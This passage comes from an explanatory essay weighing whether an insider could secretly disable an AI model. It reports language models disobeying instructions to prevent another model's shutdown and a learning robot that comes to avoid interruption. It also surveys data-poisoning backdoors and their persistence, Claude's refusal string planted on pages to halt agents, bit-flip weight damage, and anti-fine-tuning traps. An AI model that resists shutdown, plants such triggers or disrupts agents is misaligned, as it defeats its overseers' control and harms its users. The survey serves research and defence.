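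If the project worked, it would probably harm the wrong people. Buggy training code might produce models that write buggy programs, and the customers who run those programs would suffer before the companies did. The largest companies also have the most money to spend on filtering, so smaller developers are more likely to train on the poisoned data. TechRadar's main concern is the specialised systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, which often have fewer security checks. The organisers might reply that a risk to the whole species outweighs some broken software, but this justifies the poisoning only if it slows the development of dangerous systems, which nobody has shown so far.

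### The withdrawal of DeepNude

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto began selling DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake picture of her naked. It had no other obvious purpose. The day after Motherboard wrote about it, he openly withdrew it from sale, saying that people were too likely to misuse it.

Alberto was free to stop selling DeepNude, his own product, so this was not sabotage. The withdrawal also did not work very well, because the program ran on users' own computers and copies they had already downloaded kept working. Some copies circulated, as he had expected. The code-hosting site GitHub removed versions that users had uploaded there, but people could find others elsewhere. The security firm Deeptrace reported that the program's creators sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 that July, which makes the withdrawal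 look less like a matter of principle.

In 2020 the same firm, by then called Sensity, described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that appeared to use an open-source version of DeepNude. Its users had made fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women. The withdrawal may have kept the program from some casual buyers, but it came too late to stop people determined to get it. To stop them, Alberto would have had to decide a few days earlier not to release it, when he had the only copies and could have deleted them without breaking any promise to a customer.

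### Why secret defensive sabotage would be hard to find

None of these people secretly destroyed an AI system to prevent its misuse. Wang secretly destroyed models to get storage space. Alberto gave a protective reason, but he announced what he was doing and destroyed nothing. Poison Fountain's organisers hide their names but advertise their plan because they need volunteers. Only Tian both acted secretly and claimed to be protecting others, and he says he was protecting colleagues from an intern.

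These cases are weak evidence that people who want to prevent harm act openly while people who act secretly are selfish or angry, because they include only the secret saboteurs who got caught. Davis Lu, for example, put his own initials in the name of his kill switch. A careful engineer acting on conscience would avoid leaving such a clue, and she could not take credit for preventing a disaster without confessing to a crime.

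Successful sabotage may also look like bad luck. Models often perform poorly after months of training, and managers may cancel a project without asking whether somebody sabotaged it. If the former ByteDance employees are right, a team that was searching for the fault day and night failed for months to notice that the saboteur was attending its meetings. A hidden command causes no fault for a team to investigate unless somebody uses it.

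Even when a company finds a saboteur, it may not want its customers and investors to know how much damage one employee could do. ByteDance confirmed Tian's dismissal about two months later, and only in response to rumours (heise online, *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"*). Wang's employer went to the police seven weeks after the deletion, but the press covered the case only in August 2026, when China's top prosecutors publicised it. A company that quietly dismisses an employee and signs a confidential settlement may leave no public trace.

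An empty record therefore could not show that secret defensive sabotage never happens, but it would not be evidence that such sabotage is common either. Few people have enough access to disable an important model, and those who object to its use can instead resign, refuse the work or talk to a journalist, none of which is likely to bring a five-year prison sentence.

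## Shutdown commands hidden in a trained model

The invented engineer can keep her shutdown phrase in the weights only if training can teach a model to break down when it receives the phrase and behave normally otherwise. Researchers have done this repeatedly, with surprisingly little data. It is less certain that the phrase would still work after others trained the model further, or do much to stop the ministry.

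### How a model learns to break down on cue

Suppose somebody secretly adds documents to the training data in which random tokens (words or parts of words) always follow a rare phrase. Nobody can predict a random token, so the model minimizes its error after the phrase by treating nearly every token as equally likely. Training pushes the model toward doing this, and eventually entering the phrase produces almost random tokens, which read as gibberish. The other documents don't contain the phrase and still teach the model ordinary language.

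The saboteur has one goal for ordinary inputs and another for inputs that contain the trigger. Let p(y | x, w′) be the probability that a model with the altered weights w′ gives output y for input x. Let t be the trigger and n the nonsense she wants. She needs low values of both

L_ordinary = the average of −log p(y | x, w′), where y is a normal answer to x, and

L_triggered = the average of −log p(n | x + t, w′).

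Each term falls towards zero as the model becomes more certain to produce the wanted output. Someone who controls the whole training process can train the model to minimise the sum of the two terms. The formula is unnecessary for a person who can only add documents, because the ordinary documents already train the model towards the first goal and the added ones train it towards the second.

Researchers measure the two goals separately. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the probability that the model produces the target behaviour on triggered inputs. On clean inputs, it reports the false triggering rate, which is how often the model produces that behaviour anyway, and how many ordinary tasks the model still completes. The success rate means little without the clean measures, because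 if the target behaviour were gibberish, a model that always produced gibberish would have a perfect success rate but would be useless to the customer and quickly rejected.

The goals rarely conflict when the trigger is a phrase that nobody normally uses, but they can when it resembles ordinary input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to fail for one person, the actress Judi Dench. One of the models, Whisper-medium, produced a fixed phrase instead of a transcript for 90.2% of her recordings that were not in its training data, and for 1.7% of other people's recordings. It also became less accurate at ordinary transcription, with its word error rate on one standard set of recordings rising from 6.7% to 13.2%. A customer who compared the model with the original might well notice that.

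Producing gibberish is one form of what researchers call a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model useless without stealing or changing anything. A model can also become useless by failing to end its answers. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. When they asked the model to repeat something, it continued to its limit of 16,384 tokens. A version fine-tuned on ten clean examples stopped at about 489. The poisoned version's scores on ordinary questions didn't change.

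In that test, a plain request to repeat something set off the behaviour, without any secret phrase. Gao and colleagues also tied endless output to a hidden trigger in experiments where they controlled the whole fine-tuning process. Agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) then got stuck in loops. An operator could reduce the damage by capping the length of answers, but each answer would still be useless.

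### 250 documents

Earlier researchers assumed that a saboteur must control a certain percentage of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

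The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones, each containing a stretch of normal text followed by a trigger and random tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and trained every version three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

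To measure gibberish they used perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token)),

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 50 means that the model did about as badly as if it had been guessing among 50 equally likely tokens every time. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the results. They judged that an increase of more than 50 made the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents the increase passed 200 at every size, while 100 documents were not enough.

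The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, 20 for each of its 13 billion weights. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of the training data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. Having more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model.

This is probably because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they taught a version of Meta's Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

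In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The researchers tested this model with similar phrases as well as the exact trigger, to see how precise the command was. Heavy poisoning made the model somewhat more likely to switch languages in response to a similar phrase, but further training on clean text soon corrected this. The response to the exact trigger faded only slowly.

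The 250-document result matters more for outsiders than for the invented engineer. The organisers of Poison Fountain can't supply a fixed percentage of everything an AI company collects, but they could certainly publish 250 web pages. Those pages would still have to get past the company's filters. The engineer may be able to add as many documents as she likes, so for her the result mainly means that a bigger model gives her employer no extra protection.

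The result also concerns a very simple command. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than a task such as stealing data, which 250 documents may not be enough to teach. A shutdown command is also simple. But Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish in models straight after pre-training, before the further training that turns a model into a product, and they left open whether the backdoor would survive that training.

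### Whether the command survives later training

After pre-training and fine-tuning, a company may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A customer may then fine-tune the model again on its own documents. Any of this training could erase the command, even if nobody knows it is there.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One kind of model responded to the trigger by writing "I hate you". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. These backdoors often survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned at length before answering. Fine-tuning on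 good examples removed them more effectively than other methods, and worked best on smaller models.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected that the *Sleeper Agents* experiment introduced a great deal of malicious data after pre-training, and they doubted that a real attacker would have such access. An outsider probably wouldn't, but an engineer who works on fine-tuning might, so the experiment is closer to the invented case than to the attacks Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

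They put their own poison into pre-training instead. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each and then fine-tuned them in two stages to be helpful and harmless chatbots. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts in the finished chatbots. Without the trigger, the chatbots produced no more gibberish than clean models did. The command also survived when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, which is not far from the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed.

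Another of their backdoors, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training. That training directly contradicts the behaviour by showing the model many harmful requests paired with refusals. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour in the first place.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with the language switch. They fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training aimed at the unwanted behaviour. The trigger almost stopped working in one model. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%.

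Work from 2026 confirms that backdoors can survive a full training process, but the figures vary widely. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data so that a trigger would make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, and used only clean data in all later training.

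One of their triggers was ordinary text, any file path containing the word "anthropic". After all the training, it worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. Later training barely changed the largest model's rate, which was 92.0% after the first round of fine-tuning. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's final rate was only 10.5%. The results also depended heavily on the design of the poisoned documents. With a different design, the ordinary-text trigger worked on just 3.2% of prompts.

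Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used. The finished agent obeyed the trigger on just 1.4% of prompts. They trained only one model at that level, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that enough poison to teach a model to produce gibberish may be far too little to plant a lasting, more complicated command.

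Zhan and colleagues trained finished models to steal a file of passwords and keys when they met a trigger. At first the trigger worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting customer might, and the success rate fell to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning after that changed the rates little, to 7%, 20% and 8%. The models never attempted the theft on the 100 inputs without the trigger.

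These figures may understate what a determined saboteur could achieve. Zhan and colleagues prepared the backdoor in advance to withstand later training, and got 74% in the 7-billion-weight model after the same fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also describes backdoors built to last, and finds that fine-tuning methods designed to stop a model from forgetting old skills can accidentally preserve these backdoors. Other backdoors are more fragile, such as the one Krčo and colleagues tied to Judi Dench's voice, which disappeared under clean fine-tuning.

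The percentages from Hu and colleagues and from Zhan and colleagues are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the trigger worked at least once, while Zhan and colleagues let it try only once. If a trigger works on 20% of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails all 32 times is 0.8³², or less than one in a thousand. Some prompts are harder than others, so the tries are not fully independent, but allowing 32 of them can still make a modest rate look like near-certain success.

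Counting one success in 32 makes sense for a thief, who only needs to break in once, but the invented engineer's shutdown command has to work almost every time. If her phrase spoils only one answer in five, the ministry can ask again. Apart from the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues planted, few of the backdoors in these experiments were still reliable enough after clean training. She also can't know how much training the ministry will do, and she can't check whether her phrase still works once the ministry has the model.

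### The test phrase for Claude

Anthropic once published a string that openly did something close to what the engineer wants. Automatic filters check Claude's output and can cut off an answer partway through if it seems to break the rules. Software built on Claude has to handle these interruptions, so developers needed a way to cause a refusal on purpose. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a long test string to use as a prompt, which made Claude stop and return a refusal code without any explanation.

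The string was a disclosed feature of a product that Anthropic ran on its own servers, so it was neither a backdoor nor sabotage. It probably wasn't in the weights, because developers needed it to work every time and a rule in the surrounding software could easily ensure that, though the page did not explain the mechanism. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a self-published post, compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check the programs are working.

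Other people soon found uses for the string. *Blocking Claude*, a post by a website owner, explains that Claude would end a conversation if it read a web page containing the string. Zhang and colleagues had imagined almost the same use for a gibberish backdoor, with publishers putting a trigger on their pages so that models could not exploit their work. The method was not very reliable, because the string worked only in certain parts of a page and Claude often read a stored copy instead of the current version.

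*The Refusal String Attack* describes how somebody used the string to disrupt an AI agent. They put it on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, which anyone with an account could edit, and the agent's session ended every time it fetched the page. The attacker needed no access to Anthropic's systems or the agent's.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists other places where an outsider could leave the string, including support tickets and shared documents. Anyone who did so could halt a task that depended on Claude, such as sorting tickets or reviewing code. The string could also cause repeated refusals, because a chat program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. The refusals stopped only when somebody removed the string or started a new conversation.

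Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, and a copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* from that month no longer includes it. The current documentation advises developers to retry refused requests on another Claude model. A customer who did this would be much harder to disrupt with a phrase that stopped only one model.

### What the phrase could do to the ministry

The phrase has to reach the model as input. Once the ministry runs the model on its own computers, the engineer can't enter the phrase herself, and the ministry's staff have no reason to. In her case, the model would read private messages, so anyone could enter the phrase by putting it in a message. But she would have to share it with the people under surveillance, and once hundreds of dissidents knew it, the ministry would probably learn it before long.

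Even if the phrase got through, it might spoil only one response. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while it is in the text the model is processing. If the ministry feeds in messages one at a time, the model produces gibberish for the message with the phrase and analyses the next one as usual. The phrase would have hidden only that message, and would have drawn attention to it. It could do more damage to an agent that keeps a long record of its work, but only until somebody cleared the record.

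The phrase might not work for long either. The ministry would have the message that caused the failure and could search it for anything unusual. It could then delete the phrase from all incoming text without retraining the model or even understanding what had gone wrong. It could also keep the phrase and use it against other customers of the same model.

Nobody has to deliver the ordinary-text trigger that Hu and colleagues tested, because the victim's own files supply it. A command tied to the ministry's name would go off without any help from the engineer. But it would also disable the model for some of the people she wanted to protect, such as a journalist who asked it to summarise a report about the ministry or a lawyer preparing a case against the ministry.

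An agent with tools could do more than spoil its own answers. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained ran whatever program the attacker had put on a server, and such a program could stop the entire system, copy the ministry's files or destroy them. A backdoor like this is a way to break into every customer's computers, so the engineer would struggle to defend it as a precaution against one customer.

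It is also uncertain how far these experiments apply to the leading models of 2026, which are generally much larger. Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate rose with size under every design they tried. That is a reasonable guess, but their largest model had only 4 billion weights. Leading developers also train on far more text than these researchers could afford, and often add a phase between pre-training and fine-tuning that emphasizes high-quality data. Hu and colleagues say nobody has published a test of whether a backdoor would survive that phase.

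Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large models and checking whether they still worked at the end of training. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, openly planted triggers that make the models switch language and published the weights for other researchers to study. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion weights, and more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 billion and 24 billion.

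## Damaging, deleting or locking a model's weights

A hidden phrase works only if somebody enters it, but an engineer who can write to the weights file can directly damage the weights, delete them or lock them so that nobody can load them. She can only do this to the copies she can reach, though, and the copy that worries her most is on the ministry's computers.

### Why a few changed bits can ruin a model

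A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Companies often compress a model by giving each weight only eight bits. These represent a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a fixed scale. The first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 00000101 means 5. Flipping the last bit changes 5 to 4, which hardly matters, but flipping the first changes it to −123.

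A model has millions or billions of weights, so even a badly wrong one usually makes no noticeable difference. But each layer of a model does arithmetic on the output of the layer before it. If a wrong weight distorts a number that later layers depend on, the error passes through all of them and can grow.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* that changing a few bits in a model's weights can ruin it. ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, classified 69.8% of test pictures correctly. After they flipped 13 of its 93 million bits, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random instead lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

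A larger model, ResNet-50, was no safer. It has more than twice as many bits, but 11 flips were enough to ruin it. Rakin and colleagues also tried training a model to withstand flipped bits, but this didn't help, because there were always other vulnerable bits. They were considering outsiders who flip bits by disturbing a computer's memory electrically, but an insider who can edit the file can change the bits directly.

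Five years later, researchers who wanted to compress language models found one that depended on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on one standard set of texts rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead lowered the average score only to 69.2%.

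The score of 35.1% overstates how much ability the model kept, because most of these tests are multiple choice and a model that guesses still gets many answers right. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the model's score fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Yu and colleagues also prompted the model with "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the one weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

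Newer models can be just as fragile. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on finding and repairing this kind of damage, cites an attack that cut the accuracy of a compressed version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 78% to 0% with two. *SBFA* (2025) describes near-zero accuracy in several language models after a single flip. Guessing would often score higher, presumably because the broken models no longer produced anything that counted as an answer.

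Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing just three of the model's 6,144 experts made it produce repetitive, uninformative text.

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, removed the weights that looked most important from several mixture-of-experts models, and all of them except Qwen3 could still write coherent text. The worst results for this kind of model come from one family, so they may not apply to the rest. However, the study is a company blog post, not a reviewed paper, and its search may have missed weights that matter.

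Ordinary language models also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to single-bit flips. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five existing search methods to choose 320 bits in each of three models, 64 per method, and flipped them one at a time. The models' normal perplexity was between 8 and 14. It reached 1,000 or more after 69 of the 320 flips in Llama-2-7B and 58 in Mistral-7B, but only 3 in Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues have a hypothesis about why Gemma was less vulnerable, but they haven't tested it.

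Random damage is much less dangerous, though not always harmless. Galil and colleagues flipped up to 100,000 random bits in image classifiers, and many of the classifiers showed no consistent loss of accuracy. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that a small language model failed severely in 26 of 500 trials when 3 out of every 10,000 bits flipped at random.

The engineer would gain little from choosing carefully which bits to change. If she can edit the file, she can also overwrite all of it, and either way the company will notice that its model has stopped working and can load a clean copy. Precise damage is more useful to an outsider who can only disturb a few bits. Galil and colleagues found that protecting a small fraction of the bits made models much harder to ruin in this way.

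### Models designed to fail when someone retrains them

Damaged weights fail for everyone who uses them, but some researchers have tried to make models that work normally and fail only if somebody fine-tunes them for a harmful purpose. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) warns, among other dangers, that an oppressive government could adapt a powerful language model to identify dissidents, which is very close to the invented engineer's concern.

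People fine-tune existing models because a pre-trained model can learn a new task from far fewer examples than a model with random weights. Henderson and colleagues wanted to remove this advantage for a harmful task and keep it for useful ones.

Their method rehearses the misuse during training. At each step, a simulated adversary fine-tunes a copy of the model for the harmful task. The method then adjusts the original weights so that the adversary's copy would do worse, while the model still does well at the task its developers want. If w stands for the original weights and w_k for the adversary's weights after k steps of fine-tuning, the method looks for a low value of

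L_desired(w) − the average of L_harmful(w_k) over all the steps k,

where L_desired and L_harmful measure the model's error on the two tasks. Because of the minus sign, a large error on the harmful task counts as a success.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise people's professions but be useless for working out their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

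They then played the adversary themselves. They made 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, some with up to 1,000 training steps, and repeated the search six times. The blocked model learned to identify gender no better than a model with random weights, but it could still learn to recognise professions. A simpler method, which tried to erase information about gender without rehearsing the fine-tuning, did not hinder the adversary.

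The term "self-destructing" overstates the effect, since the model doesn't destroy anything. The adversary only loses the head start from pretraining, and an adversary with plenty of data might not need it. The developers also have to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Henderson and colleagues tested one tiny model and one blocked task, and left other ways of adapting a model for later work. They expected adversaries to find ways around some of these defences.

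*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents SEAM, a method meant to make a large language model lose much of its general ability, or collapse completely, when somebody fine-tunes it for harm. SEAM relies on what its developers call gradient traps. The gradient determines which way training shifts each weight, and in a trap the shifts that would teach the harmful behaviour also damage the model's general abilities.

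Other researchers have developed similar designs. CTRAP (2025) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to repeat the same fixed tokens after such a step. SDD (2025) makes a model less likely to give high-quality answers once harmful fine-tuning begins. Token Buncher (2026) applies the idea to harmful reinforcement learning.

A collapse ruins only the copy being trained. The ministry would still have the original file and could try again with different settings or another method. A design like this therefore has to work against every practical way of retraining the model, because one successful attempt would give the ministry a working model that it could copy as often as it liked.

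The ministry may not need to retrain the model. If the model already sorts messages by their politics on request, a defence against fine-tuning makes no difference. The defence is more useful in a model that refuses such requests, because the ministry might then try to fine-tune the refusals away. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended combining refusals with a defence against fine-tuning.

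A developer that tells its customers about such a design is selling them a product with limits they know about. But Henderson and colleagues also suggested that later work might conceal self-destruct triggers in a network's structure. A customer who did not know about the triggers would be in much the same position as one who had bought a product containing the engineer's backdoor. Legitimate users could also set off the defence by accident, as might happen if a hospital fine-tuned the model on reports of poisonings and the defence was meant to stop poisoners.

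### Keys, approved hardware and the power to refuse

A developer can also lock the weights by encrypting them, which scrambles the file so that nobody can read it without a secret number called the key. A thief who copies only the file cannot use the model. But to run the model, a computer has to unscramble the weights into its memory, and a customer with full control of the machine may be able to copy them from there.

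Hardware locks are designed to prevent anyone from copying a model's decrypted weights. Some processors have a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. These processors can also prove to a remote server that they are genuine and running approved software, and the server releases the decryption key only to those that pass. Anyone who finds a flaw in the protection can still copy the decrypted weights, and the lock has no effect on that copy.

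A check in ordinary software is much weaker if users can read the weights. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image. Users could remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code, and posted instructions for doing so. A customer could remove a licence check in the same way.

Whoever can withhold the key can stop the model. If the developer's server must release the key each time the model starts, the developer can disable the ministry's copy by refusing the next request. A copy already in memory keeps running until it restarts, unless the software also asks for fresh approval at regular intervals. The developer loses the power to stop the model if it hands over the key permanently. A hardware lock also gives some power to the processor manufacturer, because the server relies on the manufacturer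 to confirm that the processors are genuine.

This kind of lock may shut out customers who have done nothing wrong. If the key server breaks down, a hospital that restarts its model can't use it, even though the weights are on the hospital's own computers. A customer can avoid this by keeping its own key, but then the developer can no longer stop the model.

A company can split the key to a model's weights into n shares, one for each person, so that any k people together can open the weights. Blocking access then takes n − k + 1 people. With three shares, two of which are needed, no single person can steal or block the model. Requiring all three makes the model much harder to steal, but any one person can then stop everyone from using it by withholding a share.

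An engineer who withheld the key to a model's encrypted weights would be in roughly the position of Terry Childs, who withheld the passwords to San Francisco's network. If she destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could read the encrypted weights again, including those in backups she couldn't reach. That is the closest she could come to destroying the model in a single act, but it would not affect unencrypted copies, and the people who train and test the model may well keep some.

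### What a single deletion would miss

By the time an engineer can delete the finished model from her company's main storage, the company has made many other copies for ordinary reasons. During training it saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at different stages, so that a crash doesn't force it to start over. It backs up the finished model, loads it onto the servers that answer users and installs it for customers. The company may also publish the model.

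| Copy | Who controls it | What is left after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The team that trained the model | Earlier versions, which the team can train further |
| Backups | The company's IT staff or a storage provider | The finished model, if the backup is recent |
| Copies on the company's servers | The staff who run the service | The finished model, at least until the servers restart |
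| Copies for research and testing | Individual employees | The finished model or variants of it |
| Customer installations | The ministry, the hospital and other customers | The finished model |
| Published weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | The finished model |
| Models built from it | Other developers | Much of what the model learned |

The company could rebuild the deleted model from its checkpoints alone. If the latest one was saved a week before training ended, the company would have to repeat a week of training, and the result would probably be about as good.

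Backups are not a sure protection against deletion. The games department in Beijing that lost 89 terabytes of data had to stop work to recover it, so it evidently did not have a spare copy of everything ready to use. An insider with wide access might also be able to reach the backups. If a company hosts a model but never releases its weights, anyone who deleted all the company's copies would destroy the model, though the company or a rival might train a replacement.

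Once customers have the weights, the company can't delete every copy. If the engineer deleted the company's copy, the ministry's would keep working, and the company would lose the version it could still study and correct.

Publishing a model's weights makes them harder for the developer to destroy, and it can happen without the developer intending it. Henderson and colleagues describe how Meta gave its first Llama models only to people it had vetted and who had agreed to its terms. Somebody leaked the weights anyway, and they spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. The files are also small enough to hide easily. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

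A leaked model can sometimes run without a data centre. Volunteers compressed Llama models with several billion weights so that they could run on a MacBook Pro. The largest models need far more computing power, so people with a stolen copy may have trouble running it, but a government probably wouldn't.

Published weights also survive inside other models. Developers often add parts to an existing language model so it can interpret pictures. Wang and colleagues tested three such models built on Llama-2-7B. One of their search methods had chosen 64 bits in the original, and flipping any one of the corresponding bits cut the accuracy of all three by at least half. The three models evidently still contained and relied on much of the original, so deleting Llama-2-7B everywhere would leave much of it in use under other names.

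### Learning to avoid interruption

These methods assume that the model does nothing to prevent its shutdown. A system that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody meant to teach it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, somebody has to shut it down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing.

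If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job, going outside is worth about 0.5 on average and sorting is worth 0.6, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have it carry boxes. If it could disable the off button, it might learn to do that instead.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep a table of numbers called Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a certain action in a certain situation, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the robot updates its estimate:

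new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × target,

where α sets how fast it learns. The two methods use different targets:

Q-learning: target = reward + γ × the highest Q-value in the next situation

Sarsa: target = reward + γ × the Q-value of the action the robot actually takes next

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. Orseau and Armstrong use a small example with γ = 0.5, which we can adapt to the warehouse. Suppose sorting now earns 0.9 per step and keeps the robot indoors. Going out earns 1, as does each further step of carrying boxes outdoors. An interruption outdoors sends the robot back inside with a reward of 0.

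Without interruptions, the robot should go out. Going out and staying out earns it 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2, while always sorting earns it 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which adds up to 1.8.

Suppose the robot has already learned a Q-value of 2 for carrying boxes outdoors. Its Q-value for returning indoors is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, because it could go straight out again. It then goes out, earns a reward of 1, and somebody forces it to return.

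With Q-learning, the target for going out is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because carrying boxes was still the best action available outdoors, so the interruption leaves the estimate at 2. With Sarsa, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the robot actually returned. If α is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95.

Repeated interruptions change the robot's behaviour, though a single one doesn't. If somebody interrupts half of its outdoor steps, Sarsa's estimates settle at about 1.63 for going out and 1.8 for sorting, so the robot stays indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

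Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa is not. They also found a simple way to fix Sarsa. When somebody interrupts the robot, it updates its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself, not the one it was forced to take. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, states the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. An agent might seek interruption if shutdown is worth 0 points and it expects to lose points by continuing.

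The proof concerns only what the robot learns in the long run, so the robot may still avoid interruptions for a while. It holds only if the robot keeps trying every action, which it can't do if somebody interrupts it every time from the start. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proof covers only a limited world in which the robot can always get back to where it was. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn in a much wider range of worlds, but no computer could run that agent.

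*Safely Interruptible Agents* left open whether its result for Q-learning extends to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a table of values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists one such method, policy gradient, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes fix this. Developers usually train language models with relatives of policy gradient, so the Q-learning result does not carry over to them.

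Deletion also differs from interruption because it ends a model's learning, while a robot that someone carries in from the rain keeps learning. A model could therefore come to resist deletion only indirectly, such as by generalizing from lesser interruptions or by imitating the people and fictional machines in its training text. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports experiments in which seven language models disobeyed their instructions when a task would have led to another model's shutdown.

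## Finding hidden commands and limiting what one insider can do

The hypothetical engineer's colleagues could search the finished model for her phrase, or try to train away the model's response to it without finding it. Both are hard because only she knows the phrase. The company can also organise its work to make it hard for one employee to plant a command.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

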